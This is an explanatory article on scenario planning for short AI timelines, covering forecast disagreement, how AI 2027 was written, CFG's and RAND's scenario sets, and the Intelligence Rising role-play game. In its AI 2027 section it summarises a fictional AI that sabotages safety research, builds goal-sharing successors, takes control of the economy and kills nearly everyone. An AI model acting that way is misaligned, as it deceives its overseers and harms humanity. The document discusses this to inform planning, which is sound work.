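# Scenario Planning for Short AI Timelines

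## What it means to plan for transformative AI within months

Scenario planning for short AI timelines means preparing for the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform the world very soon. An organisation, such as a ministry, research institute or AI company, assumes that a major AI milestone will arrive within months or a few years. It then works out how events might unfold, what it would do and what it would lack. Some groups write the scenario as a detailed story, while others run tabletop exercises in which participants play assigned roles and make decisions.

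RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of scenario exercises called Day After AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual work). *Infinite Potential* by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describes one of them, Two Moonshots. Players who advise the President of the United States learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a US$200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, the players' advice depended on how much time they thought there was to act, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who expected the first to reach AGI to gain an advantage wanted a response too fast for the government's usual procedures. Much of the argument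 about what to do was therefore about what "AGI" and "12 months" meant in the briefing, and neither term has a settled meaning outside the game.

### The basic terms

Two Moonshots is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which people play roles and decide how to respond as a situation unfolds. The company's sudden claim is an inject, new information that the organisers give players to advance the scenario. *Infinite Potential* is an after-action report, which records what players decided and what the organisers concluded.

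Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, introduced this definition in 2016. It is based on a system's effects on the world, whereas definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the forecasting literature, uses "AGI" for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models wrote most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, require only that a system match humans on "a wide variety" of cognitive tasks, while some forecasters require it to match the best human experts at virtually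 all of them. Years could pass between the first system that meets the loosest definition and the first that meets the strictest.

Years could also pass between the development of a capability and its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when productivity, jobs or the balance of power measurably shift. American factories took two to four decades from their first use of electric power to gains across the whole sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may be a poor guide. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

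In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a given milestone will arrive. People tend to quote one year from it and leave out the rest, which causes trouble. To see why, suppose a planner assigns probabilities to AGI's arrival date as follows.

| Arrival of AGI | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
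| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most probable year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2030. The tails are the less probable periods at either end of the forecast, with a 10% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 and a 25% chance that it has still not arrived by the end of 2035. The forecaster can therefore say "most likely 2028", "around 2030" and "quite possibly not for a decade" without contradicting herself, but three people who each hear one of these statements will form different ideas of what she thinks. If she prepares only for 2030, she will be unready in the 45% of cases where AGI comes sooner.

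A short timeline is the assumption that the milestone comes within months to about three years. Someone can plan for one without thinking it is the most likely case. The planner above might well prepare for 2027, even at a one-in-ten chance, if being unprepared would do enough harm.

A forecast gives a probability for an event or date that people can check later. A scenario describes a course of events that people use for planning, and it need not be the most probable one. A detailed scenario is almost never probable as a whole, since ten steps that are each 80% likely given the ones before have only about an 11% chance of all happening. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is worth working through events in detail even when the particular story is unlikely.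 A plan sets out who does what, by when, and what observation would make them change course.

### Months until what?

"Within months" has at least three readings. Each has its own clock, and each calls for different work.

The most familiar measure of a timeline is the time from today until transformative AI arrives. The most important one here is lead time, the time between deciding on an action and its taking effect. A training programme that produces its first safety researchers in two years doesn't help if AGI arrives in ten months, and neither does a statute that takes three years to pass. Preparation therefore means finishing what existing staff, money and legal powers can finish, and considering whether anything else would also be useful later. Planners call an action robust if it is worth taking whether transformative AI comes early or late, and timeline-contingent if it is worth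 taking only when the milestone falls within a certain period. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

Warning time is the period between when decision-makers learn of a development and when they must respond. It has little to do with the year in which the development occurs. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND gave a United States Senate subcommittee the example of a leading company announcing that its forthcoming model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Governments might have days to respond, whether the announcement came in 2027 or 2040. If a capability first exists inside a company, outsiders get no warning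 until the company discloses it or someone leaks it.

A better estimate of when transformative AI will arrive helps little in planning for it. Standing capacity helps more, such as officials who can tell a real technical claim from an inflated one and an agreed way for a government to deal with AI companies. Players in Two Moonshots asked for both. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues more generally that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory and that leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about it.

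Takeoff is forecasters' term for the time between AI at roughly the human level and AI far beyond it. It might be short because of a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research speed up that research, which yields better systems that speed it up further. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which even partial automation starts this loop. Under a wide range of assumptions, going from AI that slightly accelerates research to AI that can fully replace the researchers may take a few years, rather than the decades one might have guessed.

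Nobody has measured an AI takeoff, so estimates of its length rely on judgement. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, simulates the period from fully automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. When Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, adjusted the simulations in August 2026, he randomly assigned each run a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. In a quarter of the runs he also imposed a minimum of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that an idealised model might miss. He presents both adjustments as judgement calls.

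A takeoff lasting a decade would give people time to study the first human-level systems and adjust, but if it lasts months, anything that needs slow human deliberation has to be settled beforehand. This includes who may order a halt, how a company guards its models against theft, and what rival governments have promised each other. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reason this way in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, that is, to make it reliably do what its developers intend. They also think that using a misaligned AI to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

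The time until AGI arrives, the notice beforehand and the length of the takeoff can vary independently. AGI might arrive in 2040 with two weeks' notice and a three-month takeoff, or next year with ample notice and then a decade of gradual improvement. Two Moonshots gives players up to a year's notice of the Chinese programme's claimed arrival at AGI, but no notice of the American company's announcement.

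### Kahn, Wack and nearcasting

People reasoned from imagined futures long before they worried about AI, and some of that work was done at RAND. Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist, worked there in the 1950s on nuclear war, a subject with almost no record to generalise from. He described sequences of events by which such a war might begin, escalate and end, and called them "scenarios", a word he borrowed from film and theatre. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener wrote that scenarios were meant to draw attention to causes and points of decision. A scenario is useful because it leads to a moment when somebody has to choose, and planners can then ask whether that person would be able to.

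Pierre Wack brought scenario planning into business at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. His first scenarios disappointed him because they only laid out uncertainties that managers already knew about. He then began to separate what past events had largely settled from what was still open. Some oil-exporting states could not usefully spend much more revenue, so they had good reason to hold oil back. A sharp rise in price therefore looked close to inevitable, though its timing was uncertain. Shell's managers heard this before the embargo of October 1973. In two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack argued that scenarios are valuable only if they change how managers see the world.

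Both strands appear in the AI exercises. Rich Girven writes that RAND's games are meant to improve preparedness, not to predict the future (Girven). Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners work out a response to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies use scenario analysis to manage risk. They describe it as forward reasoning, in which planners develop a future scenario and then search it for risks. They contrast it with the fishbone method, which starts from a harm and works back to its sources.

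In a 2022 post, *AI strategy nearcasting*, Karnofsky named the short-horizon version and proposed answering strategic questions as if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. His reason was mostly practical. Someone who imagines AI in 2050 must also guess at the companies, training methods and governments of 2050, and can end up arguing about those guesses. Using today's world allows more concrete reasoning, and planners can ask afterwards which differences would change the answer. He also thought the case was important in itself, because if transformative AI does come soon, there is little time to work out what to do.

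In a companion post, Karnofsky applies the method to an imagined company, Magma, which has good reason to think it could build transformative AI within a year. Magma also has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky asks what Magma should do with that time, which is a more specific question than how humanity should handle advanced AI.

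A nearcast holds only while the world still resembles the present it assumes. If AGI is twenty years off, the companies and techniques in the scenario will probably be the wrong ones. The method therefore works best when timelines are short, so its usefulness depends on how likely that is.

### How far apart the forecasters are

They are very far apart, though part of the distance comes from forecasting different things.

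The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones. The lowest is the automated coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

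The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). To count as AGI, a system must be sold commercially and must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists.

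Sarma and colleagues report two further estimates. The forecasting website Metaculus uses concrete criteria for AGI so that its question can be settled, and these criteria set a lower bar than many definitions. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which Sarma and colleagues describe as machines that outperform humans at every task, and separately about the full automation of labour.

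| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI on the site's criteria | About 2033 | Early 2026 |
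| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts, in Sarma and colleagues | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | 2023 |

The last two rows are 69 years apart, even though they come from the same survey. Machines that can do every task better than people would presumably make full automation possible quite soon, so the gap reflects the wording of the questions at least as much as respondents' expectations about AI.

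A forecast's conditions matter as much as its milestone. The November figures apply only if nobody deliberately slows development by much, and since August the AI Futures Project has made all its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible. A planner who thinks a pause is likely should expect later dates than theirs. The panel's 2050 date has a different condition, that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the medians, a rough method, gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and puts the unconditional median somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

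The panel also answered half a year before the estimate that was the biggest reason for the November update. In that estimate, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, judged that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, although they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. Mowshowitz read the same evidence and thought the update moved in the right direction, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

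Single-year predictions from prominent people are harder to use. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, though in December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away. He has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the matter seriously. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The Korean commentator Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will know how to score the prediction.

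Even with all this set aside, real disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Recently, forecasters who expected faster progress have been more accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The institute's own survey gives a small example. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, at an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

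However, those are test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in real research work than such charts imply, and that the gap between forecast and reality is widening. If he is right, a forecast that relies on test results will predict progress too early, even if it has predicted other test results well. A good record over 18 months is also weak evidence for a claim about 2040 or about an intelligence explosion next year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters in 2025 and found none of them especially reliable.

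The choice of forecaster makes a large practical difference to one of the three clocks, the time until arrival. The AI Futures Project's forecast implies close to an even chance of arrival within about a year, while the panel's median of 2050 gives little reason to expect it within months. The panel's median doesn't indicate how much warning there would be or how long takeoff would last.

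## Choosing the premise and writing the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a dated story about the future of AI, running from mid-2025 to about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean at the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Early in 2027, its systems come close to automating coding, and China steals one of them. In about a year, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Partway through, staff find signs that the newest system is sabotaging safety research, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

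Kokotajlo had tried the method before. In an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), he traces it to a workshop at AI Impacts, where participants wrote stories about the future against a timer. Many described a day in someone's life around 2035, while Kokotajlo started from the present and put dates on events. He spent about two months, working half-time, expanding his story into a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021). By his team's account, he got many things wrong but predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs.

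He also found that writing year by year raised questions he would not otherwise have asked. Once everybody in the story was talking to chatbots, people were bound to ask them about their feelings and opinions, so he had to decide how the chatbots would answer. He guessed that companies would train them to be dull, and that users would then demand more personality.

### Fixing the milestone and the date

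A short-timeline scenario needs a milestone and a date before the plot is written. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those for which preparation is inadequate. By those criteria, the date need not be likely. *AI 2027* was an attempt at prediction, so the team wanted a date they believed in, but they disagreed about which date that was.

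Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began work in January 2024. Lifland, who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's to 2031, but the team kept the story's date at 2027. Lifland told AXRP that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and that moving the story would have taken a lot of work. Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that changing the date would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning about four in five futures would go more slowly.

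The most likely year for AGI (the mode) usually falls before the median because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades from now. That long tail makes the median later without changing the mode. In the invented forecast given earlier, the mode was 2028 and the median was 2030. Even the most likely year can have a low probability, such as the 20% for 2028 in that forecast.

Writing a scenario as a story also tends to make its dates early. Lifland asks us to imagine that some extreme event has a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always writes the most likely outcome for each month will never include one, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63% (1 − 0.97³³). Many possible surprises, such as a war over Taiwan, a deep recession or strict regulation, would slow AI progress, so AI is likely to advance faster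 in a story without surprises than its author actually expects. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, although critics would then have objected to each one.

Whether a one-year error matters depends on how the reader uses the story. The dynamics among companies, governments and AI systems would be much the same in 2028, but the error would matter to an organisation working out lead times. A two-year training programme that opened on the day of publication would produce its first graduates just as OpenBrain automates coding. If the story's events came a year later, those graduates would have worked for a year by then.

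Many readers took the date as a confident prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph to the foreword saying they had never been sure of 2027. Some newspapers still compared the old mode with newer medians and so overstated how much the forecasts had changed. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, which was about three and a half years later than the 2027 mode but about two and a half years later than his earlier median.

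### Listing what has to be true

*AI 2027* came with five supporting forecasts, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals AI systems would end up with. In Lifland's account to AXRP, the process was messier than making the forecasts first and then writing the story they implied.

The computing forecast did come early, and the team put its numbers almost directly into the story. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on a network of data centres that draws two gigawatts of power. These numbers are easy to adjust later because small changes don't affect the plot. The goals forecast also shaped the story. The team didn't know what a misaligned AI would want, so they listed hypotheses and chose the one they thought most likely. In the story, the AIs come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalls giving that outcome a probability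 of perhaps 10% or 20%. The security forecast supports the story's theft with an argument that companies guard their models too poorly to keep them.

The takeoff forecast helped set the spacing between milestones. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then divides by how much AI speeds up the work, which the team calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. As a made-up example, a step that would take humans alone four years takes six months if the multiplier averages eight. The next step begins with better AI and a higher multiplier, which is how several years' worth of research fits into 2027.

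The timelines forecast came late, and Lifland describes it as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. The date came from Kokotajlo's judgement. When the writing started, he felt that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that the main job left was to train them for those. Critics have since attacked the timelines model. A fault in the model removes an argument for 2027, but it doesn't affect Kokotajlo's judgement, which is harder for an outsider to check.

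*AI 2027* also says where its evidence becomes weaker. Its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI's own contribution to research starts to change those trends. The scenario treats it as plausible that the changes it places in 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower, so a year's progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Most of the important decisions fall in this less certain period.

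### Writing the events

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. In the published version, each chapter covers several months until the end of 2026, and most chapters for 2027 cover a single month. When the team reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to run tabletop exercises, then used ideas from them as they continued writing. About 25 exercises informed the scenario.

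Kokotajlo told Sun about a game in which players used very capable AI to build lie detectors that worked. American and Chinese leaders could then agree to a treaty that nobody would otherwise have trusted, because they could question each other's governments every day about whether anyone was breaking it. The president also used the detectors to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The authors had not been thinking about lie detection.

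A plot like this depends on giving each actor its own aims and letting those aims conflict, so that the race can get worse even if no actor is foolish. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain wants to beat both China and its American rivals, and it keeps the White House informed because only the executive branch can stop it. China's leaders have a harder choice, because their spies can probably steal a model only once before OpenBrain tightens its security. Stealing now gets them a weaker model, but if they wait, they may not be able to steal the better one. They wait, and steal the next model in February 2027, just after the president has turned down nationalisation and settled for extra security requirements.

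While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo had noticed something similar in an unpublished scenario. Companies a few months behind the leader have a new reason to call for safety rules, which would slow the leader down. An organisation that expects the whole industry to oppose regulation might miss the moment when some companies start to support it.

National politics was the weakest part. The authors had a forecast for computing power but none for politics. They asked think-tank researchers and congressional staff, found that nobody knew, and went with a best guess. An earlier draft had California passing SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, but the bill later failed. In the published story J. D. Vance wins the 2028 election, and Kokotajlo asks readers not to make much of it. According to the footnotes to *AI 2027*, the authors also specified the type of contract that finances OpenBrain's work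 with the government only to be concrete.

### Branching at a decision

The story splits in October 2027, when the committee votes on whether to slow down. If OpenBrain races on, its misaligned AI builds successors that share its goals, gradually comes to run the economy, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. If OpenBrain slows down, it switches to a safer way of building AI and gets systems that do what people want, although it has only a few months to check them.

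The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the other ending to show how things might go well from the same starting point, and found it more difficult. Lifland told AXRP that they spent a while on a version in which solving alignment takes longer than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. He considers that failure a useful result. It suggests that a company with a rival just behind it has little room for caution, but the difficulty came partly from the story's premises. By October 2027 in the story, China has a stolen model and is only months behind. A writer who branched in 2025, before the theft, would have had more room to write a believable slower version.

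The AI Futures Project later recommended the same exercise for testing policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. A treaty proposal, for instance, might sound sensible until the writer has to say who signs it, in which month, and what the other side has been doing meanwhile.

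### Letting outsiders attack the draft

The largest round of comments came at the end of December 2024, when more than 100 people marked up the draft. Across all rounds, the reviewers included dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical AI research. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project thanks Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about near-term AGI, among others. The page also lists rewards of $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

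A premise gets harder to change with every chapter that relies on it, while reviewers can fix details at any stage. The team took a couple of months to work through the December comments. When Kokotajlo's median moved in February, two months before publication, the team kept the story's existing timeline. Outside reviewers can probably help more if they see the date and the list of assumptions before anyone writes the plot.

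### The arithmetic of detail

The probability that a whole scenario comes true is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the earlier ones. The ten 80% steps mentioned earlier therefore have about an 11% chance of all happening (0.8¹⁰), and twenty such steps have about a 1% chance. Each step in a ten-step scenario would need to be about 93% likely for the whole scenario to have an even chance. *AI 2027* contains far more than ten claims, and Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small".

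This is true of every detailed future, including one in which AI stalls and life goes on as before. A reader can fairly judge one story less plausible than another only if the two are about equally detailed.

An organisation seldom needs the whole story to come true, either. Suppose that step four of the ten is the theft of a leading company's model. The probability that the first four steps all happen is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A theft might also happen if an earlier step failed, so its total probability is higher. Theft is therefore at least 3.8 times as likely as the complete story. A security team preparing for it can ignore incidental steps, such as who wins an election, unless they change what the team has to do.

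The same calculation shows where a story is fragile. If the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research, and the speed-up turns out to be small, nearly everything after that step will be wrong. Writers can help by marking the few steps on which the rest depend. Otherwise, readers may give every step equal weight or be persuaded by the detail, which can make a story seem more likely even though it lowers the story's probability.

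### One story or several

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose to write a set of five scenarios for *The future of AI*. They are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each opens with its assumptions. Plateau's are that high-quality data runs out, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest.

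CFG has also published its method. The researchers listed 25 factors that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were reasonably independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether there is a binding international safety agreement. Treating each factor as true or false gave 512 combinations, and the researchers looked through pairs and triplets of factors for combinations to discard. They then grouped what was left into about ten storylines, drafted them year by year and sent them to 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry.

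The procedure makes CFG's choices visible, but not neutral. One rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations by discarding any future with an escalating arms race between the United States and China but no automated AI research, because CFG thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a national security priority without it. But governments could well race just because they expect such automation, and RAND's Two Moonshots game opens with something close to this, a huge Chinese state programme to reach AGI. CFG also dropped futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse, because it thought the misuse cases mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered the others unlikely. A reader who took the set as a representative sample of possible futures would therefore be too pessimistic about open models.

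Expert review changed this project's structure as well as its details. CFG had assumed that the arms race in its scenario would end in open conflict, but after the review it added an ending in which the rival powers settle into a long standoff.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight futures for the balance of power between states. A RAND summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain from it. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

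A set of scenarios like CFG's or RAND's suits an organisation that has to choose a policy before it knows which future it will face. A ministry can test a proposed law against all ten of CFG's endings to see where it fails. If the law helps in both Plateau and Take-off, it is a robust action in the sense used earlier. A single story can't show this because it follows only one timeline.

CFG gave no probabilities because it wanted readers to take every path seriously, so the ministry won't learn how much to spend on each future. Leaving them out is reasonable in a workshop but makes budgeting harder, because ten futures with no stated likelihoods can easily end up with a tenth of the money each.

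A single story is better for following cause and effect. The writer can see China's dilemma over when to steal a model only after deciding how good each model is, how well OpenBrain guards it and what happens after a theft. Readers can also check later whether dated claims were right. Two people who have each written a dated story can find the month in which their expectations first differ and argue about that instead of AI in general.

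The scenarios also branch on different kinds of events. *AI 2027* branches on a vote, so a reader can ask who should be present and what they would need to know. CFG's Plateau branches on whether an enormous training run in 2027 succeeds, which a planner can watch for but nobody can vote on.

Both forms take a long time to produce, which is a problem when the premise is that little time remains. CFG worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and warns that even a month or two can substantially change the outlook. *AI 2027* took about 15 months from first draft to publication, which left less than two years before its main events. Kokotajlo has also run a much quicker version, in which participants get three hours to write a scenario each and another hour to read everyone else's. At one session the organisers taped the stories to a wall in order from the fastest future to the slowest. This format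 produces a set of complete stories in an afternoon, but their quality depends on who writes them. His team's open contest for alternative scenarios drew about 15 entries, most of which he thought were poor.

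## Role-play exercises that run through years of AI development

In a written scenario, the writer decides what every government and company does. In a role-play exercise, different people make those decisions, each playing one actor, and a facilitator works out the combined result. In RAND's Day After AGI games, players face a single emergency for about two hours. Longer role-plays cover months or years of AI development turn by turn, so a player may find in turn five that something she did in turn two has ruled out the best response.

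### Intelligence Rising as free-form play

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out an unstructured role-play about AI strategy with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). From 2018, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea into the game now called Intelligence Rising.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early games, in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they had time for. A game had four to eight turns of one or two years each, so it covered 4 to 16 years. In each turn, the players negotiated and chose private and public actions. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator, and announced them in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. According to CSER's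 *Intelligence Rising*, play typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged.

In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a basic income that helped keep most people content, and reports that somebody had developed AGI. Insiders' confidence that the system was safe ranged from 25% to 75%, and China was about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars. The facilitator determined both the pace of technology and the effects of the players' actions, so details like the Mars colony reflect what four people could imagine and are hardly any evidence about what will happen by 2035.

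The designers intended some of the oddity. They wanted players to act realistically without being too conservative, and suggested that one action in ten be something the player thought only 10% likely. This partly remedies the lack of surprises that Lifland saw in written scenarios.

Each session ended with a debrief. The facilitator revealed whatever had been secret, and the players judged how well they had met their roles' goals. They also noted what had surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues considered the debrief crucial because results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or his beliefs about how technology and politics work.

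### Putting the judgements into rules

The designers wrote the first complete set of rules during a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. Players form four teams, two for states and two for technology companies. An early version had eight roles: China's president and minister of national defence, their American counterparts, and the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent.

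Each turn, a team takes up to two policy actions of its own design and divides its research effort among projects. Teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. Research follows a "technology tree", a chart on which earlier technologies unlock later ones. In the 2020 rules, a team assigns units of "talent" to a project, publicly or secretly, and rolls one die for each unit to see whether the project succeeds. The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

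A president is limited to two policy actions, so one who uses them on a chip ban and a cyber defence programme has none left for a treaty.

In one version of the game, a team wins if one of its four scores stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops such a technology without enough safety work. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, which describes a larger game, considers having no victory conditions because that feels more "scientific", but concludes that players would not find it satisfying. However, some players will pursue a victory condition in ways their real counterparts wouldn't.

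With the rules written down, sessions became more consistent, and CSER notes that they needed less expertise to run. Outsiders can also read a rule and object to it, which is harder with a facilitator's intuition. But a rule can be as wrong as an intuition, and the same error then affects every session that uses it.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024 the team ran 43 games lasting almost 200 hours in total, or a little over four and a half hours each. For the 2025 study, a specialist in eliciting expert judgement asked the three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about recurring storylines, what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, and how their own views had changed. The findings are therefore the facilitators' considered impressions, and terms such as "generally" and "often" reflect the facilitators' judgement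 rather than a count.

Technology firms generally ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, according to the study, as quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The rules encourage racing, since a team makes visible progress by moving along the technology tree. Avin and colleagues had already noticed that in almost all games, players put all the resources they could into buying more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous.

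The gap between what firms told governments and what they did depends less on the game's assumptions about technology, because it requires only a company that gains from looking safe and a government that can't see the company's research decisions. Both conditions can hold outside the game. Even a ministry that believed nothing else in the scenario could ask how it would check a company's claim that a new system was safe. One weakness is that players in the early structured games knew least about the company roles. Many had at least some idea of what an American president wants, but not of what a technology chief executive or the head of an AI lab wants, so some of the duplicity may reflect how outsiders imagine executives behave.

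In these exercises, governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The facilitators reported growing concern about this over the years. Such outcomes depend heavily on the facilitator's rulings. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* gives a firsthand account of a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, where the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. That ruling is reasonable, because China loses less from a war that stops chip production if it already can't buy the chips. But another moderator might have reasoned that an invasion would wreck the factories and gain China nothing, and left the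 odds unchanged, which would have taught the players a different lesson about export controls.

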